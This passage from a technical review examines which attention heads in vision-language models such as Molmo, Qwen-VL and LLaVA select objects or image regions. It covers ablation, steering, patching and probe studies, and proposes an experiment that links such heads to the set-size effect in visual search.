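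To test whether the attention influences the coordinates, the researchers picked two points from the same list, A and B, and replaced the attention map for A with the map for B. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for B's coordinates minus its score for A's, before the softmax. Their measure of the effect is equivalent to

$$S = \Delta_{replaced} - \Delta_{original}$$

which is zero if the replacement changes nothing and positive if it moves the model towards B. The effect also peaked sharply in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the maps of single heads, a few heads in that layer turned out to be responsible, and they named these search heads.

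Replacing maps also affected which objects came next. Suppose Molmo normally goes through the objects in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that A is object 3 and B is object 7.

- With B's map in place of A's, the model jumped from 2 to 7 and continued with 8, leaving out the objects in between.
- With A's map in place of B's, it returned to 3 after 6, but then went on to 7 instead of counting 4 again.
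- With the two maps exchanged, it jumped ahead to 7 and continued from there. When it later returned to 3, it resumed after the furthest object it had already counted.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model follows a fixed order and keeps a record of the objects it has counted. The rule "continue after the furthest object written so far" covers all three cases. This rule may not require a hidden memory, because the model has already written the coordinates of every counted object in its text.

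The fixed order may come from the training examples. In the versions of Qwen2.5-VL that the same group trained to point, the examples listed objects from top to bottom and left to right. They also trained a version on shuffled lists and replaced 600 attention maps in each of the two versions, using 200 pictures of 10 objects. They describe the shuffled version as robust to these replacements. Heads that select the next object may therefore be common to many models, while the order of selection may be specific to one training set.

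The appendix also reports search heads in Qwen2.5-VL, based on 37 replacements in 13 images. To test whether the model needs the heads, the researchers ablated them by setting their attention to all visual tokens to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 examples. Removing even a few of the top-ranked heads lowered accuracy substantially, while removing random heads or the lowest-ranked ones did not. The samples are small, and the researchers do not say whether they drew the random heads from the same layers as the search heads. If the search heads cluster in a few layers that matter for reading the image, random heads from other layers are a weak control.

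Qwen2.5-VL already attended to one object at a time, though less precisely, before the group trained it to point. This comparison covered only cases where the untrained model named the right object, and that model was very poor at counting in this way. Still, training to point seems to have strengthened an ability the model already partly had.

### Redirecting attention between comic panels

Pointing is a special case because the text consists of locations. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, asked whether similar heads operate when a model describes a picture in ordinary words. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has 36 layers with 32 heads each, 1,152 in total, and comic strips with six panels in a row. For each strip they asked what was happening in the first panel, the second and so on. They scored every head by how much attention it sent from the last token of the prompt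 to the right panel:

$$G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,j}$ is the weight on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. The 100 heads with the highest average score over 500 strips are the gaze heads, most of them in layers 20 to 28. While the model described a whole strip, their attention rested on the first panel, moved to the second within a few tokens of the text doing so, and continued in this way to the end.

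Next, the researchers forced these heads to attend to a panel the researchers chose, then asked the model for the main event in the strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 tests, compared with 14.6% when they forced 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 instead. Forcing all heads produced mostly gibberish. When the researchers switched the chosen panel every 50 tokens, the model switched to describing the new panel but kept numbering its panels 1, 2, 3.

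Gandikota and Bau compare the 14.6% with a chance level of one in six. This comparison is misleading because their scoring counted any nearly unchanged answer as a miss, so heads with no effect would score 0%. The random heads therefore did redirect some answers. Their success rate rose to 38.6% when the researchers drew them from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, without the restriction to late layers. The gaze heads still led by 45 points, down from 69.

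The effect carried over to photographs. The researchers directed the heads to the area around one object and asked the model to name the main object in that area. The model named the right object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for the random heads. It was right less often for small objects (61.7%), which matters for search displays because their letters are small.

Three other Qwen3-VL sizes, Qwen2-VL, Ovis1.5 and InternVL3.5 reached 63 to 73% on comic strips. Two LLaVA models reached 35% and 39%, and Bunny-3B reached 8%. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form when developers train the encoder together with the language model, since LLaVA and Bunny were trained with frozen encoders. They present this as a hypothesis because the models differ in other ways.

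### Finding the panel, passing on its place and reading it

In the comic experiments, the question or the experimenter specified the panel by its position. In visual search, the target is specified by a description, which the model has to match to a location. Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, using strips in which every panel contained a shape and a letter. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?", and it had to give the letter immediately.

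The researchers used activation patching, copying internal states from a source run into a target run with a different picture and question. They chose the letters so that each kind of information a copy might carry would lead to a different answer, which is much more specific evidence than a change in accuracy. For example, the star might be in panel 5 of the source picture, while panel 5 of the target picture contains a W. If the model answers "W" after the copy, the copied state carried the place and not the letter, because the model still read the letter from the target picture.

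They found three groups of heads that work in sequence. The last column shows how often copying a group's output, values or queries changed the answer to the letter at the source's place.

| Heads | Number | Layers | Token where they act | Function | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads | 16 | 15–21 | The word for the shape | Match the request to a panel | 85.9% |
| Relay heads | 16 | Mostly 19–23 | The colon before the answer | Bring the panel's place to the answer | 87.5% |
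| Gaze heads | 32 | 19–34 | The colon before the answer | Read the letter at that place | 74.0% |

Random heads from the same layers did this in at most 0.1% of cases when used in place of the binding heads, and never when used in place of the gaze heads. Of the 32 gaze heads, 23 are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau found. Those heads therefore belong to the reading step, which comes after the model has selected a panel.

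The binding heads come closest to what a search for the red T would need. The researchers copied the heads' queries and keys, first separately and then together. Copying the queries of eight heads changed the search target in 81.0% of cases, and copying the image keys of eight heads changed the target's apparent location in 83.1%. Copying both changed the location itself in 95.0%. The attention weights therefore depend jointly on the question and the picture, and the answer depends on the weights. The same heads worked when the question named a colour instead of a shape. The heads' behaviour meets the functional definition of selection fairly well, although nobody built them for that purpose. It also agrees with the stages that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL.

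When several panels contained the shape, the model had to list all the letters. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the comma after a letter predicted, with 99.3% accuracy by layer 21, whether each panel contained the shape. The model thus marks all matching panels in parallel, and only the reading and writing are sequential. This is closer to Guided Search than to checking every item.

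The comma also carries what the researchers call a cursor, the place in the image up to which the list is complete. In a target with hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, they inserted the state from a source that had just answered from panels 2 and 4. In 98.4% of cases, the model next answered from panel 6, the first heart after panel 4. This result rules out a count of the letters written, which would have led to panel 3, and a set of finished panels, which would have led to panel 1.

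The model normally moves from the cursor to the nearest unwritten panel to the right. When the researchers supplied the third answer and then the first, it continued with the second in 95.6% of lists. In the similar test with exchanged maps, Molmo did not return to the objects it had skipped. Both models keep track of what they have written, but they use that information differently.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its gaze heads. When they hid the image from everything except the shape word and the gaze heads at the colon, 95.1% of answers stayed the same, so these two are enough for the task. But when they hid the image from the gaze heads alone, 88.2% of answers still stayed the same, because the tokens between the shape word and the colon also encoded the letter. The figure fell to 2.6% only when they hid the image from both those tokens and the gaze heads.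 The gaze heads can therefore control the answer, but the model can usually answer without them.

### Identifying an object and locating it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied how models name an object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They used two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL-3.5. From each photograph they made a second version with the object removed and the background filled in. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the original run into the run without the object, and calculated

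$$MF = \frac{P_{without} - P_{patched}}{P_{without} - P_{with}}$$

where $P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. An $MF$ of 1 means that the one head restores everything the model lost with the object, and an $MF$ of 0 means that it restores nothing.

Nearly all heads scored close to 0. The few with high scores were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. LLaVA therefore has a few heads that carry information about an object. Gandikota and Bau found no comparable gaze heads in LLaVA, so a search for one kind of head can miss others with related functions.

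Naming and locating relied on largely different heads. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But removing the naming heads also made the bounding boxes much less accurate. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. That order is plausible, but for comparison they removed heads with scores near 0, which are probably unimportant for most tasks. Removing other heads from the same layers as the naming heads would have been a more convincing test of whether the damage was specific to the naming heads.

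Other experiments in the study are consistent with grouping. When the researchers copied tokens from an object into the area around it, the predicted box grew to include them. They also shuffled the tokens within an object and concluded that their arrangement hardly affects the box. That conclusion holds for the smaller LLaVA model, whose score stayed at 35.3%, but not for InternVL, whose score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%. At least in LLaVA, an object's extent seems to depend mostly on which neighbouring tokens look as if they belong to it.

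The photographs contained only one object of each category that the researchers asked about, so a model never had to choose between two dogs, let alone find one red T among sixteen red Ls.

### Steering and necessity

Several of these studies choose heads by where they attend and confirm the choice by intervening. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined how far the result depends on the way of choosing. They scored all heads in Qwen3-VL-8B in twelve ways, combining three choices:

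- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the answer.
- The pictures were strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

Each score produced its own list of the top 100 heads. Lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the pictures changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the tokens changed. It is therefore misleading to speak of "the" heads that attend to objects without saying how they were found.

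Kadir and Sonntag then tested every set in two ways. Steering forces the heads to attend to one region and shows whether they can move the answer. The test pictures combined four photographs in a grid, with the correct answer $c$ in one cell and a wrong answer $d$ in another. For a set of heads $S$, the steering score is

$$CERS = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

where $S \to c$ means that the heads attend to the cell with the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in that case and 0.3 when the heads attend to the wrong cell, the score is 0.6.

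Masking instead stops the heads from attending to the image at all and shows whether the model needs them. The model had to name the object in a photograph from four options. The researchers measured how much the mask lowered the probability of the correct option, and subtracted the drop for an unrelated photograph:

$$NCS = \text{drop}_{matching} - \text{drop}_{unrelated}$$

The subtraction is meant to remove damage that doesn't depend on the picture's content. A drop of 0.15 with the matching photograph and 0.02 with the unrelated one gives a necessity score of 0.13.

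They compared each set with layer-matched random controls, which are random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The table shows four of the twelve sets. The *Gaze Heads* scoring method measures attention from the last token after a question about a position.

| Pictures | Question | Attention from | Steering | Controls' mean steering | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | Position | Last token | −0.003 | −0.039 | −0.009 |
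| Comics | Object | Question | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.116 |
| Photographs | Position | Last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |
| Photographs | Object | Question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |

None of the twelve sets steered significantly better than its controls. Steering scores for single random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with one random set, as in *Gaze Heads*, can make almost any set look special or useless. The results for necessity were much clearer. The random controls averaged within 0.004 of zero, and the two sets found by naming an object and measuring attention from the question scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the mean of 250 such controls. The *Gaze Heads* setting showed no necessity.

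The strength of the intervention helps explain why random heads steer so well. Suppose a head normally gives the chosen region a share $R$ of its attention, the rest of the image $I$ and the text $T$. Adding $\beta$ to the scores inside the region and subtracting it from the rest of the image changes the region's share to

$$R' = \frac{e^{\beta}R}{e^{\beta}R + e^{-\beta}I + T}$$

A head that attends mostly to text, with $R = 0.001$, $I = 0.01$ and $T = 0.989$, gives the region 0.3% of its attention at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$. For a head that already attends to the region, with $R = 0.3$, $I = 0.2$ and $T = 0.5$, the share rises from 59% to almost 100%. Weak steering therefore preserves the difference between the two heads, while strong steering makes both attend mainly to the region. Kadir and Sonntag used a strength of 10,000, the default in the code for *Gaze Heads*. They report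 that in a pilot with weaker steering, several of the discovered sets did seem to stand out from random ones.

These results don't refute the comic experiments. Kadir and Sonntag measured steering on a different task, with fixed options instead of free descriptions, and the difference in the comic experiments (83.1% against 14.6%) is large even for a single random set. On another group of tasks, heads found with the *Gaze Heads* score steered slightly better than layer-matched random heads (0.139 against 0.102). But the fact that these heads can steer the model in the comic experiments no longer supports the inference that the model normally relies on them.

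*How VLMs Plan What's Next* suggests why heads that can steer the model's answer may not be necessary for it. There, the model had already read the letter at the tokens between the shape word and the colon, so it could do without the gaze heads at the end. Kadir and Sonntag found the same pattern on photographs. Hiding the image from one of the necessary sets of heads only at the question and the options gave a score of 0.140, the same as hiding it everywhere, while hiding it only at the last token gave 0.000. Much of the reading happens while the model processes the question, before it starts to answer.

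The main necessity test used single photographs, which leave nothing to select, so heads could be necessary just because they carry visual information. A second test used grids of four pictures and compared hiding the cell that contained the answer with hiding another cell. The same two sets of heads scored 0.381 and 0.333 out of a possible 0.716, and every set found from the last token scored 0.007 or less. This is better evidence that the heads carry information about what is in a particular place, although choosing among four cells is still much simpler than searching a crowded display.

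### What is missing for the set-size effect

The models in these studies have learned to select objects or regions in an image. The best example is Qwen3-VL-8B's binding heads, whose attention depends on the question and determines which panel the model reads, even when the model answers immediately. Molmo's search heads control which object it points to next, and gaze heads can control which part of a picture a model describes.

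None of these studies has yet linked such heads to the loss of accuracy in crowded displays. The comic strips had only six panels and the grids four cells, and the model answered almost perfectly on the strips with shapes. A single feature identified the panel in those strips, so the task did not require the binding heads to perform a conjunction search. For crowded conjunction displays with immediate answers, the only evidence is a correlation involving Qwen2.5-VL's attention to similar distractors.

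Several explanations therefore remain possible. The binding heads might match the wrong letter more often as similar letters are added, which would make failed selection a cause of the set-size effect. They might instead select the right location, but the visual tokens there might hold too little detail. It is also possible that the gaze heads extract the letter correctly but a cautious decision rule still produces "no".

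## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

To decide between failed selection, missing detail and a cautious decision rule, researchers have to change something inside a model and measure the set-size effect again. Many published comparisons instead record where a model attends, or test what a classifier can read from the model's internal states. Both methods help find candidate mechanisms, but neither shows what the model's answer depends on.

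### Attention maps and human gaze

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model attends to the places where people look, this is only weak evidence that both select in the same way. The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 students looking at 200 photographs. The students described either the whole scene or what one person in it was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four small captioning models for the same two tasks. Two of the models wrote their captions with a transformer and two with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word.

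The LSTM models matched human gaze better. Their attention maps correlated with people's gaze 81 to 89% as strongly as two people's gaze correlated with each other, compared with 47 to 74% for the transformer models. Yet the LSTM models hardly selected anything. The researchers divided each picture into 196 patches and calculated the entropy $H$ of the attention map, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even attention. The effective number of attended patches is then

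$$n_{eff} = 196^{H}$$

For the LSTM models, $H$ was about 0.999, equivalent to covering 195 of the 196 patches. Human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 or 26, depending on the task.

An almost even map can score well because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the patches. A patch weight of 0.0052 ranks above 0.0051, just as 0.5 ranks above 0.01. The human benchmark was also low, at 0.27 and 0.25, and the best model's correlations with gaze were only 0.24 and 0.22. When the task was to describe the whole scene, a standard formula for finding conspicuous regions did about as well without a language model.

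If a model's maps reflect selection for a task, they should also change when the task changes. The maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.35 for the transformer models, 0.66 for people and about 0.75 for the LSTM models. The LSTM models, which best matched human gaze, therefore changed their maps least between tasks. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may match gaze well because they also cover places people look at while exploring the picture.

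Separate from the Delft study, Han Zhang's *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to visual search. It used 4,887 photographs that people had viewed either to find an object or to remember the scene. Two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, had to point to every place they would examine for each purpose.

When the object was present, Qwen's points for the search task correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people searching, but only at 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising the scene. Qwen could have produced this difference just by locating the object. But in photographs without the object, the correlations were still 0.45 for searching and 0.19 for memorising, so the model also pointed to places where such an object was likely to be. Maps made from the attention weights in both models' language layers showed the same dependence on the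 task, though they matched gaze less closely.

This is evidence that attention in the language model depends on the request, as learned selection requires, but not that the answer depends on that attention. In the search task, the models chose similar places to people, but the order of their points matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a shuffled order did.

Training a model on human gaze more directly separates how well it matches gaze from how accurately it answers. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 58 people as they worked on charts, counting tasks and visual searches. A larger model turned the recordings into written reasoning that referred to image coordinates, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these texts. The table shows four versions. In the middle column, one bit means that a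 human fixation is twice as likely under the model's coordinates as under a uniform guess. One half of the human data scored 1.97 bits against the other half.

| Fixations used to write the training examples | Match with human gaze, bits per fixation | Accuracy on search benchmarks, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 49.9 |
| All fixations for that picture | 1.04 | 45.3 |
| Fixations from other pictures | 0.01 | 47.0 |
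| Fixations as a rough guide | 0.84 | 52.9 |

The version trained on every fixation matched human gaze best but was the worst at searching. The version trained on fixations from the wrong pictures searched slightly better, although its coordinates did not match human gaze at all. Using the fixations as a rough guide improved both search and the match to human gaze compared with using none, so gaze can contain useful information. The comparison uses the coordinates the model writes, which may differ from where its attention heads attend.

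Sarch and colleagues make the point that equal performance can result from different strategies, citing *Matched outcomes, divergent gaze* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), which compares search by people and by models with a simulated fovea. A poor match with human gaze is also weak evidence against selection, because there is less reason to expect a model without a fovea to select the places where people look.

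### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a model's internal state. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, the Cambridge group used probes to test whether Llama 3.2 90B solves easy searches in earlier layers than hard ones. They sampled 300 images per experiment and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt in one early, one middle and one late layer. They trained linear and small non-linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

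In the digit task, the probes succeeded at earlier layers when the target had a unique colour than in either of the harder searches. The search for a combination of colour and shape required deeper layers than the single-colour search, although the model performed similarly on both. The group compares this with the human brain, where early visual areas handle simple salience and searching for combinations of features involves higher areas.

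Probing three layers gives only a coarse picture of a network with dozens. The test sets were also small. With 60 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. More importantly, the result is compatible with every explanation of the set-size effect. A colour difference is large, so a probe should be able to detect it after little processing, regardless of whether noise, lost detail, interference or failed selection impairs the harder searches.

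A probe can also read information that the model never uses. Suppose the internal state is $h = a\,u + b\,v$, where $a$ represents the target's location and $b$ something else, and the model computes its answer from the score $w^{\top}h$. If $w$ is at right angles to $u$, then

$$w^{\top}h = a\,w^{\top}u + b\,w^{\top}v = b\,w^{\top}v$$

and the location has no effect on the answer, although a probe could read $a$ perfectly. Llama itself shows why this matters, because it was barely better than chance at finding targets defined by a combination of colour and shape. If a probe can read the right quadrant from its internal state on such displays, the model is mostly failing to use that information.

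A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by removing it. With $u$ scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h - (u^{\top}h)\,u$ and checks whether the answers get worse. Savietto and colleagues ran a similar experiment, replacing a model's code for red with its code for blue.

Researchers could learn more about the set-size effect, and narrow down where to intervene, by training probes on the visual tokens and testing them at several set sizes. If a probe's accuracy falls along with the model's, the information the model needs may already be missing or hard to read at the probed layer. If the probe stays accurate at 64 letters while the model fails, the failure probably arises later.

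### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make the most different predictions when an experimenter changes one property of the task and keeps the others fixed. In the table, "better" and "worse" describe how well the model distinguishes displays with a target from displays without one. The model answers immediately except in the column on reasoning tokens and the row on viewing.

| Explanation | Larger items, same number | More items, same size and spacing | More shared features, same number | More reasoning tokens allowed | Candidate selection heads off |
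|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and the decision rule | Better if the items become easier to tell apart | Worse by the amount that a constant $d'$ predicts | Worse as $d'$ falls | Little change | No loss of $d'$ that grows with set size |
| Lost resolution | Much better | Worse only through noise | Worse mainly if fine detail identifies the target | Little change | No loss of $d'$ that grows with set size |
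| Viewing, if the model can crop | Fewer crops needed | More crops needed | More crops needed | Better if the model uses them for more crops | Worse if the heads choose the crops |
| Interference | Little change | Worse than a constant $d'$ predicts | Much worse, often with false reports | Better if the model describes items separately | Worse if the heads keep items apart |
| Sequential processing | Little change | Worse, because one pass cannot check every item | Worse if more items need a check | Much better, especially in large displays | Worse if the heads choose the next item |
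| Learned selection | Little change | Worse if attention spreads to more items | Worse if the heads choose similar items | Better if the heads take up items in turn | Loss of $d'$ that grows with set size in conjunction search |

No single column can tell all the explanations apart. Larger letters could help by restoring lost detail or by raising $d'$, which also flattens the curve under the noise account. The second column distinguishes these accounts from interference, because the experimenter can estimate $d'$ at 4 items and use it to predict accuracy at 64. If accuracy falls further than predicted even though size and spacing stayed the same, the items must be affecting one another.

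Testing the column on reasoning tokens requires a different experiment from Wick's. Wick measured how much reasoning the models wrote without a limit, whereas this test limits it to, for example, 0, 100 or 400 tokens. A model that is cut off too early may also answer badly because it was not trained to be interrupted. The experimenter should therefore apply the same limits to the feature search, and include a version that replaces the reasoning with dots. If dots help as much as written descriptions, the gain does not come from checking items in words.

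Interference and learned selection make similar predictions in most columns of the table, because selecting one object is a way of avoiding interference from the others. Changing the images will therefore do little to distinguish the two explanations, so experimenters have to change the model's attention heads.

### A design for an open model

The following design is a proposal. It combines published methods, but none of the studies discussed so far ran the whole experiment.

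1. **Displays.** Each display contains 4, 16 or 64 letters, and half the displays contain a red T. The distractors are black Ts in the colour search, red Ls in the shape search, and both in the conjunction search.
2. **Layout.** Every letter has the same size and sits in the middle of its own cell. If one visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels, a cell of 96 × 96 pixels gives each letter nine tokens. The letters form a square block of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 cells on a canvas of fixed size, and the block's position varies in steps of one cell.
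3. **Answer.** The model must answer "yes" or "no" immediately. The experimenter records the scores of both words, which show how close the decision was.
4. **Candidate heads.** Using separate pictures, the experimenter finds heads whose attention moves to whichever item the question names. The list stays fixed from then on.
5. **Ablation.** The experimenter switches off the candidate heads and measures accuracy for every set size and search type, then repeats this with many layer-matched random controls.

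Crowding could still increase with set size in this layout, even though the distance between letters does not. A letter in a 2 × 2 block has 3 neighbours, counting diagonals, while a letter in an 8 × 8 block has 6.6 on average. A ring of grey Os around each block would give every letter in the block 8 neighbours. The largest block and its ring would fit on a canvas of 10 × 10 cells, and the model would always receive 900 visual tokens. The Os differ from the target in both colour and letter shape, so they should rarely cause a false report.

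The search types should also be about equally hard at 4 items, or the ablation may appear to spare the colour search just because that search is easy. Soni and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their feature searches. The experimenter could make the colour search harder by replacing its black letters with letters in a slightly different red. The shape search is useful because it requires the same detail as the conjunction search without requiring the model to bind colour and shape.

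In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau found candidate heads using only forward passes, without training or labelled examples. But Kadir and Sonntag showed that the scoring method matters, so an experimenter should test lists of heads from several methods. A good score would use the same picture with two questions, one about the red T and one about a black L, and measure how much a head's attention moves from one letter to the other. A head that always attends to red letters would score low.

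The random heads should come from the same layers as the candidate heads and preferably give a similar share of their attention to the image. Otherwise the comparison may show only that the model needs information from the image. It is also better to spread each head's attention evenly over the letters, keeping the total the same, than to switch the head off completely. This stops the head from selecting a letter but still lets it use information from the image.

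### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the experimenter runs the conjunction search and gets these percentages of correct answers:

| Heads switched off | 4 items | 64 items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads, average of all sets | 93 | 72 | 21 |
| Candidate heads | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| Extra damage from the candidate heads | 3 | 17 | 14 |

With $A$ for accuracy, the extra set-size cost is

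$$E = \big[A_{cand}(4)-A_{cand}(64)\big]-\big[A_{rand}(4)-A_{rand}(64)\big] = 35-21 = 14$$

percentage points. Learned selection predicts a positive $E$ in the conjunction search and an $E$ near zero in the feature searches. In a colour search, for example, accuracy might fall from 92% to 88% with random heads off and from 90% to 86% with the candidate heads off. The candidate heads would then matter slightly at both set sizes, but they would not contribute to the set-size effect.

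The fall in accuracy averages 21 points across the random sets, 14 points less than the fall for the candidate heads. Whether that difference is large depends on how much the random sets vary. If their standard deviation is 4 points, the candidate heads are 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If it is 10 points, they are only 1.4 above it, and some random sets will probably show an equally large fall. One random set is therefore not enough as a control. With 250 sets, the experimenter can count how many show a fall at least as large as that for the candidate heads.

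If the four percentages are treated as independent and each is measured on 1,000 displays, the standard error of $E$ is about 2.5 points for a comparison with a single random set. With 100 displays each, it would be almost 8 points, and an effect of 14 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A positive $E$ would show that the model relies on these heads more in crowded displays, but not that the heads cause the ordinary set-size effect. In the example, accuracy falls by 21 points even with the candidate heads intact, and removing them makes the fall steeper. The heads would therefore be reducing the loss of accuracy from extra letters.

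If the heads instead caused the fall by selecting the wrong letters in crowded displays, switching them off might do less harm at 64 items than at 4, because they would no longer be helping at 64. A negative $E$ would therefore not rule out selection.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Percentages are misleading near 100% or near chance, because the same loss of sensitivity can lower accuracy by many points or hardly any. Under the maximum rule with 64 items, reducing $d'$ from 2.8 to 1.8 lowers accuracy from 72% to 58%, but reducing it from 6 to 5 lowers accuracy only from 99% to 96%. An ablation that damages all searches equally could therefore look as if it affected only the conjunction search. The Delft colour searches, with error rates below 5%, would have hidden almost any such damage.

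Accuracy also mixes sensitivity with a preference for one answer. To separate them, the experimenter can convert the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ into a $d'$ for the whole display:

$$d'_{display} = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The biases that Zhang and colleagues found show what a difference this makes. A model with 91% hits and 50% false alarms resembles their results for the plain conjunction search at 256 items. It is right 70.5% of the time and has a $d'_{display}$ of 1.34. A model with 21% hits and 1% false alarms resembles their hardest three-dimensional search. It is right only 60% of the time, but its $d'_{display}$ is 1.52. The less accurate model is the more sensitive one.

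A hit rate of exactly 100% converts to an infinite $d'$, so researchers usually add half a trial to the hits and half to the misses. When the hit rate is close to 100%, $d'$ then depends heavily on that correction and on the number of trials. It is better to choose displays on which the model is right about 65 to 95% of the time with randomly chosen heads turned off.

Under the maximum rule, even $d'_{display}$ falls with set size. For the worked example, it is therefore more useful to estimate $d'$ per item, assuming the best criterion at each set size:

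| Heads switched off | $d'$ per item at 4 items | $d'$ per item at 64 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| Candidate heads | 3.18 | 1.47 |
| Loss from the candidate heads | 0.36 | 1.36 |

The loss in $d'$ is nearly four times as large at 64 items, so the extra damage remains after the conversion. If the ablation had lowered $d'$ by 0.36 at both set sizes, accuracy at 64 items with the candidate heads off would have been about 66% instead of 55%. The ablation would still have increased the effect of set size on accuracy by about 3 points. So only the other 11 of the 14 points are evidence for selection.

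### Moving the selection to another item

Ablating attention heads can show that a model needs them, but not that they select an item. To test for selection, the experimenter has to redirect the heads' attention to a different letter and check whether the model's answer changes to match that letter. A yes-or-no question about whether the target is present is unsuitable, because a wrong "no" could mean either that the heads now select a distractor, such as an L, or that the intervention damaged the model.

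Instead, every letter could have a small grey digit from 1 to 4 next to it, and the question would be which digit stands beside the red T. The experimenter runs the model on a second picture with the red T in a different place, and copies the output of the candidate heads into the run on the first picture. The digits are different in each relevant place, so the answer indicates what the copy changed:

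| Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 1, the digit beside the red T in the first picture | The copy did not change the selection |
| 2, the digit in the first picture at the new place | The selection moved |
| 3, the digit beside the red T in the second picture | The copy carried the digit itself |
| 4, which stands in none of these places | The intervention probably damaged the model |

The digits' roles should rotate from trial to trial in case the model prefers one of them. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues used the same logic to show that the heads they found carry a panel's position rather than the letter in it. Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 similar letters would be new.

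A further version would test for failed selection by taking displays of 64 letters in which the model wrongly answered "no" and directing the candidate heads to the missed T. If the answer changes to "yes", the T's visual tokens contained enough information and the heads had not selected it. If the answer stays "no", the tokens may lack detail, the model's threshold for answering "yes" may be too high, or other heads may control the answer.

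This version needs displays without a target as a control. On these displays, directing the heads to a red L should leave the answer at "no". If the answer changes, the intervention may just make the model say "yes" more often. The experimenter should also direct random heads to the same places, and use a weak intervention, because a very strong one makes almost any head attend to the chosen region.

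### Which parts exist already

Researchers have crossed set size with search type many times, but usually without keeping the spacing and number of neighbours constant. Haputhanthri and colleagues found search heads in Molmo and showed that removing similar heads from Qwen2.5-VL harms its performance. Kadir and Sonntag compared ablated heads with 250 layer-matched random sets, using single photographs and grids of four. Two groups moved a model's selection from one object or panel to another, in small grids and strips of six. Experiments still need to measure how the effects of these interventions change as similar letters fill the display.

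### Obstacles

Switching off one set of heads may change nothing if another set can also find the red T, and the experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't select. This is a realistic worry, since Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the same answer in 88% of cases when Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues hid the image from its gaze heads. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can switch off larger and larger groups of heads, at every token of the question instead of only at the last one. Switching off more heads also does more general damage, so the random sets used for comparison have to grow too.

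Ablation can put the model into a state that never occurred in training, and the model might then answer "no" to everything or stop following the instruction. The experimenter can check for this by asking about a display with a single letter, which requires no selection. If the model can no longer name that letter's colour or shape, the candidate heads do more than select. Replacing a head's output with its average over many displays usually disrupts the model less than setting it to zero. The experimenter should calculate that average separately for each set size, because otherwise the replacement may also give the model wrong information about how many letters are in the display.

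Some open models may search too poorly for the experiment. Llama 3.2 90B was so close to chance on combinations of colour and shape that an ablation could hardly have lowered its accuracy. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately on displays of 50 letters with nearly perfect accuracy. Using a model trained this way would solve the problem, but the training might have created the heads that the experimenter finds, in which case they would not explain the set-size effect in the untrained model. Running the experiment before and after training would show whether the heads were already there.

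Outside researchers can test closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only by changing the picture, the question or the amount of reasoning. Only the developers could run the ablations. If an open model and a closed one responded alike to changes in size, number and shared features, a common mechanism would be more plausible. This would still be an inference from behaviour, with the same weakness as inferring serial attention from human search slopes.
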